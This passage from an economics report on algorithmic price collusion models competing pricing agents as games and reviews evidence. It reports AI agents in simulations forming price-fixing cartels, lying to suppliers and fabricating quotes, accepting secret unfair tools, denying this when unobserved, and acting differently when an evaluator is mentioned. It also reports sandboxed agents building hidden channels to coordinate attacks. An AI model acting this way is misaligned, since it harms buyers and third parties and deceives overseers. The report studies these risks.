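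The figures also suggest how two stations could reach this outcome without planning it. Suppose each station's profit follows the same pattern as the market's average margin. Apart from the cost of the software, a station then loses nothing by adopting alone and gains if its rival adopts too, so both may buy the software in case it helps.

### Rental software and the shared vendor

Rental software adds a vendor that may hold data from many competing landlords. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the economists who studied petrol pricing, describes the vendor as a hub and the landlords who adopt its software as spokes. Competition suffers if the vendor helps those landlords coordinate.

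The US Department of Justice alleged in its 2024 complaint against RealPage that landlords gave the company non-public lease data and that its software used the pooled data to recommend rents. If so, RealPage resembles the mediator in a communication equilibrium. Such a mediator needs players to report their private information honestly. Software that reads a landlord's leasing records directly largely avoids this problem, although the landlord can still reject the recommended rent.

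Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019, using data they collected by hand on which buildings had adopted pricing software. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in busts than other buildings nearby, as expected if the software responds faster to demand. They also found signs of coordination among adopters, which they estimated raised rents by about $25 a month per apartment. This estimate requires a model of what competing landlords would have charged, so it rests on more assumptions than the comparison of petrol margins.

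In November 2025, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage that would bar its software from using competitors' non-public data to recommend current rents. The company could train its models on such data only if they were at least a year old. Advertised rents would remain available, but a landlord can offer a new tenant the first month free without changing the advertised rent. If the vendor could no longer pass on information about such discounts, each landlord would again have to infer rivals' secret price cuts from its own vacancies, as in Stigler's account.

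### Language models in test markets

Outside the academic experiments, the main evidence of price coordination by language-model agents comes from two AI companies' tests with simulated customers, not from real markets.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

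Andon Labs then ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a cartel. Email volume does not explain the whole difference, because the share of Fable 5's emails about coordination was more than twice Opus 4.8's.

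These cartels were explicit, since the models negotiated them by email. Trigger policies are also hard to use as an explanation because the simulation lasts a year and the models are scored on their final balances. In the two-price example, a known last period rules out High by backward induction. The models may have ignored the end date while it was far away, or the simulated market may have several one-period equilibria, which would make retaliation possible even near the end.

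Later models behaved differently. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. It also broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. A broken truce is close to an unplanned deviation test, because the logs could show whether rivals retaliated and whether breaking the truce was profitable.

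Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by the three models in its title, which played four Arena games together. This is a small sample, since even if each game had an even chance of producing a cartel, none would appear in all four about 6 per cent of the time. Cartels have also not declined steadily from model to model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer than with earlier models, but they returned shortly afterwards with Fable 5. Evidence about one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

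Fable 5 also shows why the reward function is hard to specify. It colluded and lied to a supplier, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. A reward function containing only the bank balance would not explain that refusal. The function should also include whatever training has added to the model's goals, which an outsider can learn about only from the model's behaviour.

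Purchasing agents can affect collusion among the sellers they buy from. Fable 5 behaved like the unreliable buyers in Stigler's account when it falsely told a supplier that another distributor was quoting less. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 also fabricated quotes.

Suppose that the bad signal in the two-seller example is a buyer's report of a lower offer, which both sellers hear. Purchasing agents now invent such a report in 30 per cent of the weeks in which there would otherwise be none. The probability of a bad signal rises from 0.1 to 0.37 if nobody has cut prices, and from 0.6 to 0.72 if somebody has. The most that sellers who act alike can average falls from 9.2 to

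10 − 4 × 0.37/0.35 ≈ 5.8,

which is not far above the competitive profit of 5. To earn even that, they need a discount factor of at least 0.94 instead of 0.656. An agent that lies to get a discount for its owner could therefore also protect other buyers from collusion.

### Anthropic's pricing game

In August 2026, Anthropic described a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices, with three to eight agents. All had the same wholesale cost, and each maximised its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that everyone's wholesale cost was 10 and that a price war would only destroy their margins. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

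Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices exactly through a public listings board, and Anthropic also describes this as collusion. This result is closer to tacit collusion, but the matching alone doesn't establish it. In the textbook version of Bertrand's game, where buyers choose the cheapest seller, competing sellers with identical costs also charge identical prices, at or just above cost. The distinction depends on how far the prices stood above 10, but Anthropic doesn't report this or a forced price cut.

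Similarity between the agents might explain some of the matching. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similarity can therefore lead sellers to match on low prices as well as high ones. Running each seller on a different model would show how much of the coordination depends on the shared model.

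### Where the law draws the line

If firms played the two versions of Anthropic's game in a real market, one would be illegal and the other generally lawful. Competitors who agree on a price floor break US antitrust law even if one of them later ignores the agreement, so a firm that broke its truces, as Opus 5 did, would still have acted illegally. Matching a rival's public price is generally lawful on its own, however high the price. European law similarly lets a firm adapt to what it expects its competitors to do, but prohibits direct or indirect contact that replaces the risks of competition with cooperation.

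Using software does not change that legal distinction. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee who works under the firm's direction, so the firm remains liable. In 2016 the UK Competition and Markets Authority fined an Amazon poster seller that had agreed with a competitor not to undercut each other's prices. Both companies used repricing software to carry out the agreement.

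When competitors share a vendor, it is less clear what counts as an agreement. In *Eturas*, a 2016 case before the EU Court of Justice, Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system. Its operator sent them a message about a limit on discounts and then built the limit into the system. The court held that agencies which knew about the message could be presumed to have colluded, even without contacting each other, unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting.

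A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. These prohibitions would not cover two sellers whose separate programs each learned to punish price cuts, if the sellers had no agreement.

Reid and colleagues use "colluding" more broadly than the law does, to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects without implying that an agent has human-like intent. This makes sense in a report about risk, since buyers lose as much whether or not the agents have such intent. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it aims to identify gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. Harmful coordination without an agreement is a plausible example, because each seller controls only its own agent and has no reason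 to make it compete harder.

### Which kind of monitoring fits

German petrol stations have nearly perfect monitoring, because competitors can see each other's posted prices within minutes. Their sales and some of their costs remain private, so the models with public prices and private costs fit them better than Green and Porter's does. Once the agents in Anthropic's game had only the listings board, they could also see each other's prices.

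Automated bidding in a wholesale electricity market would fit public monitoring if generators saw the market price but not each other's bids, as in the experiment by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou. A seller of standard goods who sees a published price index but not competitors' discounts is in a similar position.

Private monitoring fits agents that negotiate prices separately with each customer. Each seller sees only its own lost orders and what purchasing agents tell it, which may be false. Private monitoring would also fit landlords who advertise the same rent but secretly offer free months, provided no vendor pools their lease data.

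Where a vendor does pool those data, neither kind of monitoring describes the market well, because the vendor sees more than any landlord and can coordinate landlords through its recommendations. The email cartels in Vending-Bench also need a model that includes communication. The agents running real office vending machines may not need to be modelled as players in a game. Andon Labs describes them dealing with customers and suppliers, and unless a competing seller reacts to its prices, each agent faces a POMDP, with no other seller to collude with.

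## Conditions under which the model fails

A partially observable stochastic game can fail as a model of deployed agents in two ways. It may omit something important, such as a message channel or the fact that one company's model sets both sellers' prices, in which case the modeller can add what is missing and solve the game again. Or it may describe the situation correctly, but the agents don't play an equilibrium. A more detailed game will not help then, and the modeller has to measure what the agents do.

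### One model behind several sellers

In equilibrium, no seller can gain by changing its policy while its rival's policy stays the same. But if both sellers run copies of one model that always charge the same price as each other, one seller's policy cannot change without the other's.

In the two-price example, a developer who wants its clients to do well would have such copies charge High, even in a single period and without any threat of punishment. The developer doesn't need to supply every seller. Suppose a client's rival is another client with probability ρ, and otherwise a seller who charges Low. High then earns 10ρ + 2(1 − ρ) on average and Low earns 5, so High is better when ρ exceeds 3/8.

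The closest experimental evidence comes from Q-learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained 1,000 pricing policies in the market that Calvano and co-authors designed. Pairs that had trained together, or had started from identical random values, could reach more than 80 per cent of the monopoly gain with little or no further learning. Pairs of separately trained policies reached about 50 to 70 per cent in equilibrium. This is only indirect evidence about copies, because training together is different from sharing a model.

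Two identical programs that do not randomise test the same prices at the same time, so neither finds out what it would earn by undercutting alone. A 2021 study by Karsten Hansen and co-authors suggests this mechanism, according to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024).

The sellers still have separate owners who can each change policy independently, so it is reasonable to treat the owners as players over the months in which they review their software. Between reviews, the copies of the software may act as one decision-maker. That case is better described by a Dec-POMDP, in which a coordinator chooses one policy that every copy applies to its own observations.

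Prices that always move together are weak evidence of a single decision-maker, because a shared cost would have the same effect. A more informative test is to run one seller on a different model, as suggested for Anthropic's pricing game, and see whether the high price persists.

### Channels that the modeller left out

A POSG lists every action and observation, and an equilibrium calculation checks only deviations that use those actions and observations. In the example with independent private signals, the simple belief-free rules need a discount factor of at least 0.82. If the sellers' agents found a way to read each other's price records, they would have perfect monitoring, and the trigger policy would need a discount factor of only 4/9. At δ = 0.7, a modeller who didn't know about this access would rule out the belief-free rules and miss that the agents could collude using the trigger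 policy.

Agents sometimes create unmonitored communication channels. Rose and colleagues describe a security incident in which agents confined to sandboxes exploited a flaw in a package manager to build such channels and coordinate attacks on third parties.

Once a channel is known, the modeller can add it to the game. Zeng and Rudzicz do this for their card game, where a secret tool adds a partner's latest message or a strategic hint to an agent's observations without changing the transitions or rewards. For unknown channels, the modeller can use communication equilibria to calculate the limits of what communication could achieve. These equilibria cover any channel that only carries messages, because the mediator could imitate such a channel. They do not cover access to a rival's actual records or new actions such as side payments.

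An auditor can look for hidden channels by giving one seller a randomly chosen piece of private news, such as a cost forecast, and watching the rival's price. If the rival reacts before the seller's own price or sales could have revealed the news, information is leaking.

Asking the agents is less reliable. Zeng and Rudzicz asked four recent models that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. When the questioner could see only the answer, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Denials almost disappeared when the questioner could check the record. Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools too, so its denials are not clear evidence that it was trying to hide collusion.

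### A game that keeps changing

Vendors update their models, sellers edit their prompts, and rivals enter and leave the market, so an equilibrium calculated for one set of agents may not apply to the next. Luo and colleagues could not replicate the high prices that Fish and colleagues had found, because the original models were no longer available. With a similar prompt and no history, GPT-5-mini charged the competitive price from most starting points. GPT-5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price, whatever its opponent did.

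Slow learning makes the problem worse. Luo and colleagues note that Calvano and co-authors' Q-learners needed about 1.5 million rounds to converge, which is about 43 years for sellers who reprice every 15 minutes. In earlier studies, pretrained policies with new partners took roughly 40,000 rounds to return to collusion, or about 14 months at the same rate. Few markets would stay the same for that long, so Q-learners of this kind would have to learn most of their behaviour in simulation before a seller used them, although language models settle much sooner.

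A POSG can include some of this change by making the software version part of the hidden state and giving each update a probability, but nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. Updates do not necessarily prevent collusion. In the earlier example, replacing a program with probability 0.1 each week still left an effective discount factor well above the 4/9 that the trigger policy needs.

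If prices jump on the day the pricing software is updated while costs and demand stay the same, the modeller should treat the new version as a new game and repeat any deviation test. Earlier results apply only to the old version, even if the product's name has not changed.

### When wording changes the choice

Using equilibrium to predict behaviour assumes that each agent has a stable reward and chooses the best available policy for it. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, the models' choices depended on how an offer was worded, which casts doubt on both assumptions.

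In one experiment, twelve language models were given the rules of a bluffing game and offered either a private channel or secret strategic hints. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Refusing carried no penalty, and the tool worked only if a partner of the model's choice also agreed. Ten of the twelve accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused.

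Zeng and Rudzicz then changed the description without changing the tool. The table shows how often the two models that had refused now accepted.

| Description of the tool | Claude Sonnet 4.5, channel | Claude Sonnet 4.5, hints | Qwen2.5-72B, channel | Qwen2.5-72B, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair (standard offer) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard offer, without attributing the tool to the game's designer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
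| Standard offer, without calling the advantage unfair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Neutral: private and exclusive, with no mention of unfairness or of fighting other players | 100% | 49% | 58% | 90% |
| Standard offer, with ethical concerns added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two models accepted harmless tools, which were described just as neutrally and were open to all players, at most 37 per cent of the time, so neutral wording did not simply make them agree to everything.

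Newer models were also sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 all accepted every neutral offer of the channel when the prompt did not mention an observer. Opus 5 also accepted the openly unfair channel every time, but never accepted the openly unfair hints. Sonnet 5 refused both tools whenever the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even one who could not inspect its decision.

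A POSG can represent an agent that responds to the wording of an offer. The text is an observation, so it becomes part of the agent's private history, and a policy may accept after one text and refuse after another. But equilibrium gives the agent no reason to treat the texts differently.

Suppose both sellers in the two-price example see the same offer of a private channel. Accepting costs a seller 1. If both accept, each then earns a discounted total of 100, and otherwise each earns 50. Each seller does better to match its rival's choice, since accepting yields 99 instead of 50 if the rival accepts, and refusing yields 50 instead of 49 if the rival refuses.

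For any given wording, it is therefore an equilibrium for both sellers to accept and also for both to refuse. With six wordings, the number that Zeng and Rudzicz tested, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to combine these outcomes, and each combination is an equilibrium. In one, the sellers accept only neutral offers, and in another they accept only offers with an ethical warning. The wording can coordinate the sellers even though it does not itself affect their profits, like the coin toss in a correlated equilibrium. Only observing the models can show which wordings lead them to accept.

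Adding a dislike of unfairness to the reward would not explain the refusals, because the tool gave the same private advantage under the neutral wording. The reward would also have to depend on how someone describes an outcome, and a modeller could then fit it to any result after the fact, so it could not be used for prediction.

Instructions can also change behaviour. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points but kept the scoring rules, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, while its acceptance of the channel stayed at 100 per cent. The eight open-weight models did not change their decisions.

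Market selection is a better defence of the model. A seller interested only in profit could try several models and prompts and keep the combination that earns the most. The surviving agents might then behave as if profit were their reward, even if they would behave differently under other prompts. This defence requires the seller to notice the profit lost when an agent refuses. It also does not apply to sellers who want their agents to refuse because they fear an antitrust case.

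If an agent's choices change when only the description of the game changes, the modeller can measure how often it takes each action under many wordings. The modeller can then use those frequencies as a fixed policy in the game and simulate the resulting prices. Quantal response equilibrium, a standard model from 1995 in which agents choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, would not help much because the mistakes depend on payoffs, which are the same under every wording.

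### Best replies and knowledge of rivals

An agent may fail to find its best policy even when its reward is stable, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found with Q-learners. Luo and colleagues add that two separately trained Q-learners can earn less than the competitive profit if they stop learning before they play each other. Each has learned to respond to its training partner rather than to its new one.

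Equilibrium could still be a useful approximation if the agents had little to gain by changing strategy. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's study, however, sellers could have earned 17.5 per cent more on average by doing so. When a trained challenger can gain that much, a model of the learning process is likely to predict prices better than equilibrium does.

Nash equilibrium also assumes that agents know each other's policies. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, GPT-4.1 chose the player run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 per cent of the time when it accepted the hints. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers produced a working alliance. Each offer was independent, so GPT-4.1 could not learn from the refusals. An agent that knew its partners' policies would have chosen another player.

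Patient sellers may not need to know much about each other. Suppose a seller thinks its rival follows the permanent trigger policy with probability m and otherwise always charges Low. At δ = 0.9, following the trigger policy is worth 100m + 47(1 − m) to the seller, and always charging Low is worth 59m + 50(1 − m). The trigger policy is therefore better if m exceeds 3/44, or about 7 per cent. At δ = 0.5, it is better only if m exceeds 75 per cent.

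This calculation makes coordination look easier than it would be in a real market, because the seller considers only two policies and both sellers already agree on what counts as the high price. With 15 possible prices, a seller who charges slightly less than its rival might think it is cooperating, while the rival sees a price cut.

Modellers usually handle unknown features of a game by including them in the hidden state. A seller, for instance, then assigns probabilities to its rival's possible costs and updates them as it observes prices. This works if the sellers start with compatible beliefs and have considered the right possibilities. Otherwise, an equilibrium concept for agents with wrong models is a better choice.

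A researcher can test for a self-confirming equilibrium by having each agent forecast its rival's next price and comparing the forecasts with the actual prices, especially after a forced price cut. Forecasts that are accurate in ordinary weeks but wrong after the cut would suggest such an equilibrium.

### How much memory punishment needs

A seller must remember a price cut to punish it, but simple punishments need very little memory. Under perfect monitoring, a seller following the permanent trigger policy needs to remember only last week's prices.

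With the public signal, remembering one signal is nearly enough. Suppose both sellers charge High after a good signal and Low after a bad one, and a bad signal has probability 0.6 whenever anyone charges Low. At δ = 0.9, the difference in value between starting after a good signal and starting after a bad one is 5/(1 − 0.45) = 9.09. The average profit per week is then

10 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 9.09 = 9.18,

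compared with a maximum of 9.20 for sellers who act alike and have unlimited memory. Long memories matter more with private signals, where sellers may need to collect evidence over many weeks before reacting.

Language models can use more than the last few rounds of play. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini sometimes restored cooperation after a long competitive spell when its prompt contained a history of play against tit-for-tat and advice to predict its opponent's strategy. With a history of play against a robust Q-learner and no advice, it quickly returned to competitive prices after a defection. The two prompts differed in both history and advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much the older history contributed.

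A researcher can test whether an agent remembers a price cut by deleting the cut from the agent's records and checking whether the agent then sets a different price. The cut must also be deleted from any notes or public price charts that the agent can consult. If the agent's memory is too short for the proposed punishment, the modeller should restrict both sellers to automata that fit within that memory and look for equilibria among those.

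Prices can stay high even when players lack the memory that the model assumes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim Abada and co-authors on learners that store too little information to make threats, but still reached supracompetitive prices when they explored too little. Retaliation therefore cannot explain a high price when the memory premise fails.

### High prices without threats

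Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that supracompetitive prices can arise when both sellers optimise and neither seller's program contains an explicit threat. Economists have usually attributed such prices either to threats or to a failure to optimise.

In the basic model, two sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1, and a single buyer always buys from the cheaper one. The monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is close to zero if the price steps are small. One seller, the learner, uses an algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero. The other draws its price from the same distribution every week, whatever the learner does.

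Even a random seller keeps prices up. If it draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1, a learner that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. The learner therefore settles on a price of 1/2 and earns 0.25. The random seller makes the sale whenever its own price is below 1/2 and earns 0.125 on average. The buyer pays 0.375 on average.

The random seller can do better by choosing its distribution carefully. In numerical calculations, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find that each seller then earns about 1/e, or 0.37, so the buyer pays about 0.74. If prices can take any value, the random seller can produce this result by charging more than p with probability 0.37/p for every p from 0.37 to just below 1, and exactly 1 in 37 per cent of weeks. The learner then earns 0.37 at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes it prefer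 a price just below 1, where it makes 37 per cent of the sales. The random seller makes the other 63 per cent at an average price of 0.58, so it also earns 0.37.

These policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium if the learner's swap regret also vanishes. The fixed seller never reacts to the learner, so the learner can do no better than choose the most profitable price each week. The fixed seller could earn almost 1 this week by charging slightly less than the learner, but if it kept doing so, the learner would adjust and prices would fall.

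It is debatable whether the sellers are colluding. The learner's reaction is an ordinary attempt to earn more, and nobody designed it as a punishment. But the fixed seller's policy is worth keeping only because the learner would react to a change. If the fixed seller's owner chose the policy for that reason, the result is close to tacit collusion as economists define it.

Standard tests would give conflicting results for this market. If a deviation test forced the fixed seller to undercut for one week, the cut would be profitable and the learner would barely react, since one week hardly changes its averages. The test would wrongly suggest that the fixed seller had just failed to optimise. A regret audit would pass the learner and fail the fixed seller, because always charging just below the learner's price appears much more profitable in the data.

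The result holds only if the two sellers use different kinds of software. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use common no-regret methods that favour whichever price has earned the most on average. Differences between the sellers' programs can therefore raise prices in this model, whereas similarity raised them in the earlier examples.

The theorem's assumptions favour high prices. Total demand is fixed, so the sellers lose no customers when both charge more, and the learner sees its rival's whole price distribution each week. The theorem shows that high prices do not prove that sellers are using threats, but it does not show how often real sellers reach high prices in the way it describes.

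### Treating the choice of software as the game

In these examples, an owner chooses a program once and the program sets the prices. One way to address the failures of equilibrium is to model the owner's choice directly. Luo and colleagues do this with a meta-game in which each seller chooses a type of pretrained policy and how fast it will keep learning. They simulate the pairings to find the payoffs, then look for Nash equilibria among the choices.

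The two-price example shows how this works. The table gives a seller's discounted total at δ = 0.9 for three programs under perfect monitoring.

| Own program | Rival always charges High | Rival follows the trigger policy | Rival always charges Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always High** | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| **Trigger policy** | 100 | 100 | 47 |
| **Always Low** | 140 | 59 | 50 |

If vendors offer only the programs that never react, both sellers choose Always Low. If the trigger policy is also available, there is an equilibrium in which both choose it and earn 100. The sellers do not need to understand why the policy works, as long as they can see how the programs perform against each other.

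Luo and colleagues sort their Q-learning policies into three main groups. The first group colludes little, even with their training partners. The second colludes with those partners, but an opponent tailored to them could exploit them. The third colludes robustly, because even a tailored opponent does well by cooperating. The researchers exclude pairs that trained together and compare profits after 10,000 rounds, about three months of repricing every 15 minutes.

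When both sellers have a cost of 1, one equilibrium yields about 70 per cent of the monopoly gain, and another, in which choices are random, yields about 50 per cent. Collusion therefore persists when each owner chooses its software in its own interest. It weakens if the policies start with pessimistic estimates of future profit, or if both sellers' costs fall to 0.8, which makes undercutting more attractive.

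Collusion no longer persists when one seller's cost is 1 and the other's is 0.8. The low-cost seller gains more from undercutting, so it chooses policies that lead to little collusion. Calvano and co-authors found that sellers earned about 76 per cent of the monopoly gain with a larger cost difference, but both sellers used the same algorithm with the same settings. Their experiment therefore built in a form of coordination that is absent when each seller chooses its own software.

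Luo and colleagues also tested six strategies for GPT-5-mini, which differed in the histories and advice the prompt included. Two of them formed equilibria with profits close to full collusion. The test had only four prices and lasted 50 rounds, so it provides little evidence about larger markets or longer periods.

The approach does not assume that a program plays a best reply every week. However, it assumes that owners know their rivals' costs and how each program would perform. Leaving a program off the list can also change the prediction, just as leaving out an action can in the original game. Luo and colleagues found highly collusive equilibria among programs that use UCB, a learning rule that favours prices it has rarely tried. When they added a Q-learner with random starting values, it became part of the equilibrium, although most other Q-learning strategies outperformed it in their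 own meta-game.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between their pretrained policies, so the meta-game also does not support the repeated-game explanation of high prices, in which the threat of punishment deters price cuts. Most of the language-model strategies resembled permanent trigger policies, and the models' notes often mentioned punishment, but a strategy can resemble a trigger policy without posing a credible threat. The meta-game may still predict which software the owners will choose, even if that software does not deter price cuts through such threats.

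### When almost any price is an equilibrium

Even if every premise holds, the model's many equilibria are a problem. By the folk theorems, patient sellers can earn almost any profit between the competitive and fully collusive levels in equilibrium, so a high price is not evidence for the theory.

High prices also fit other explanations. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) surveys pricing algorithms and notes that some reach high prices by learning tit-for-tat and others through statistical mistakes.

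A fair test needs an outcome that the theory rules out. In the two-price game with perfect monitoring, no Nash equilibrium has both sellers charging High every week if the discount factor δ is 0.4. If sellers with that discount factor did so, either they would not be playing an equilibrium or the modeller would have the wrong game. The modeller has to fix the discount factor, the profits and what the sellers observe before looking at the prices. Otherwise, the modeller can always make the theory fit by choosing a slightly higher discount factor or a convenient belief.

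Existing experiments give mixed results on this kind of test. Language-model sellers competed when told to ignore future profit, as the theory predicts, although patience could also make a model more likely to avoid price wars. In the trading simulations by Dou and co-authors, profits stayed high even when prices were too noisy for trigger policies to work.
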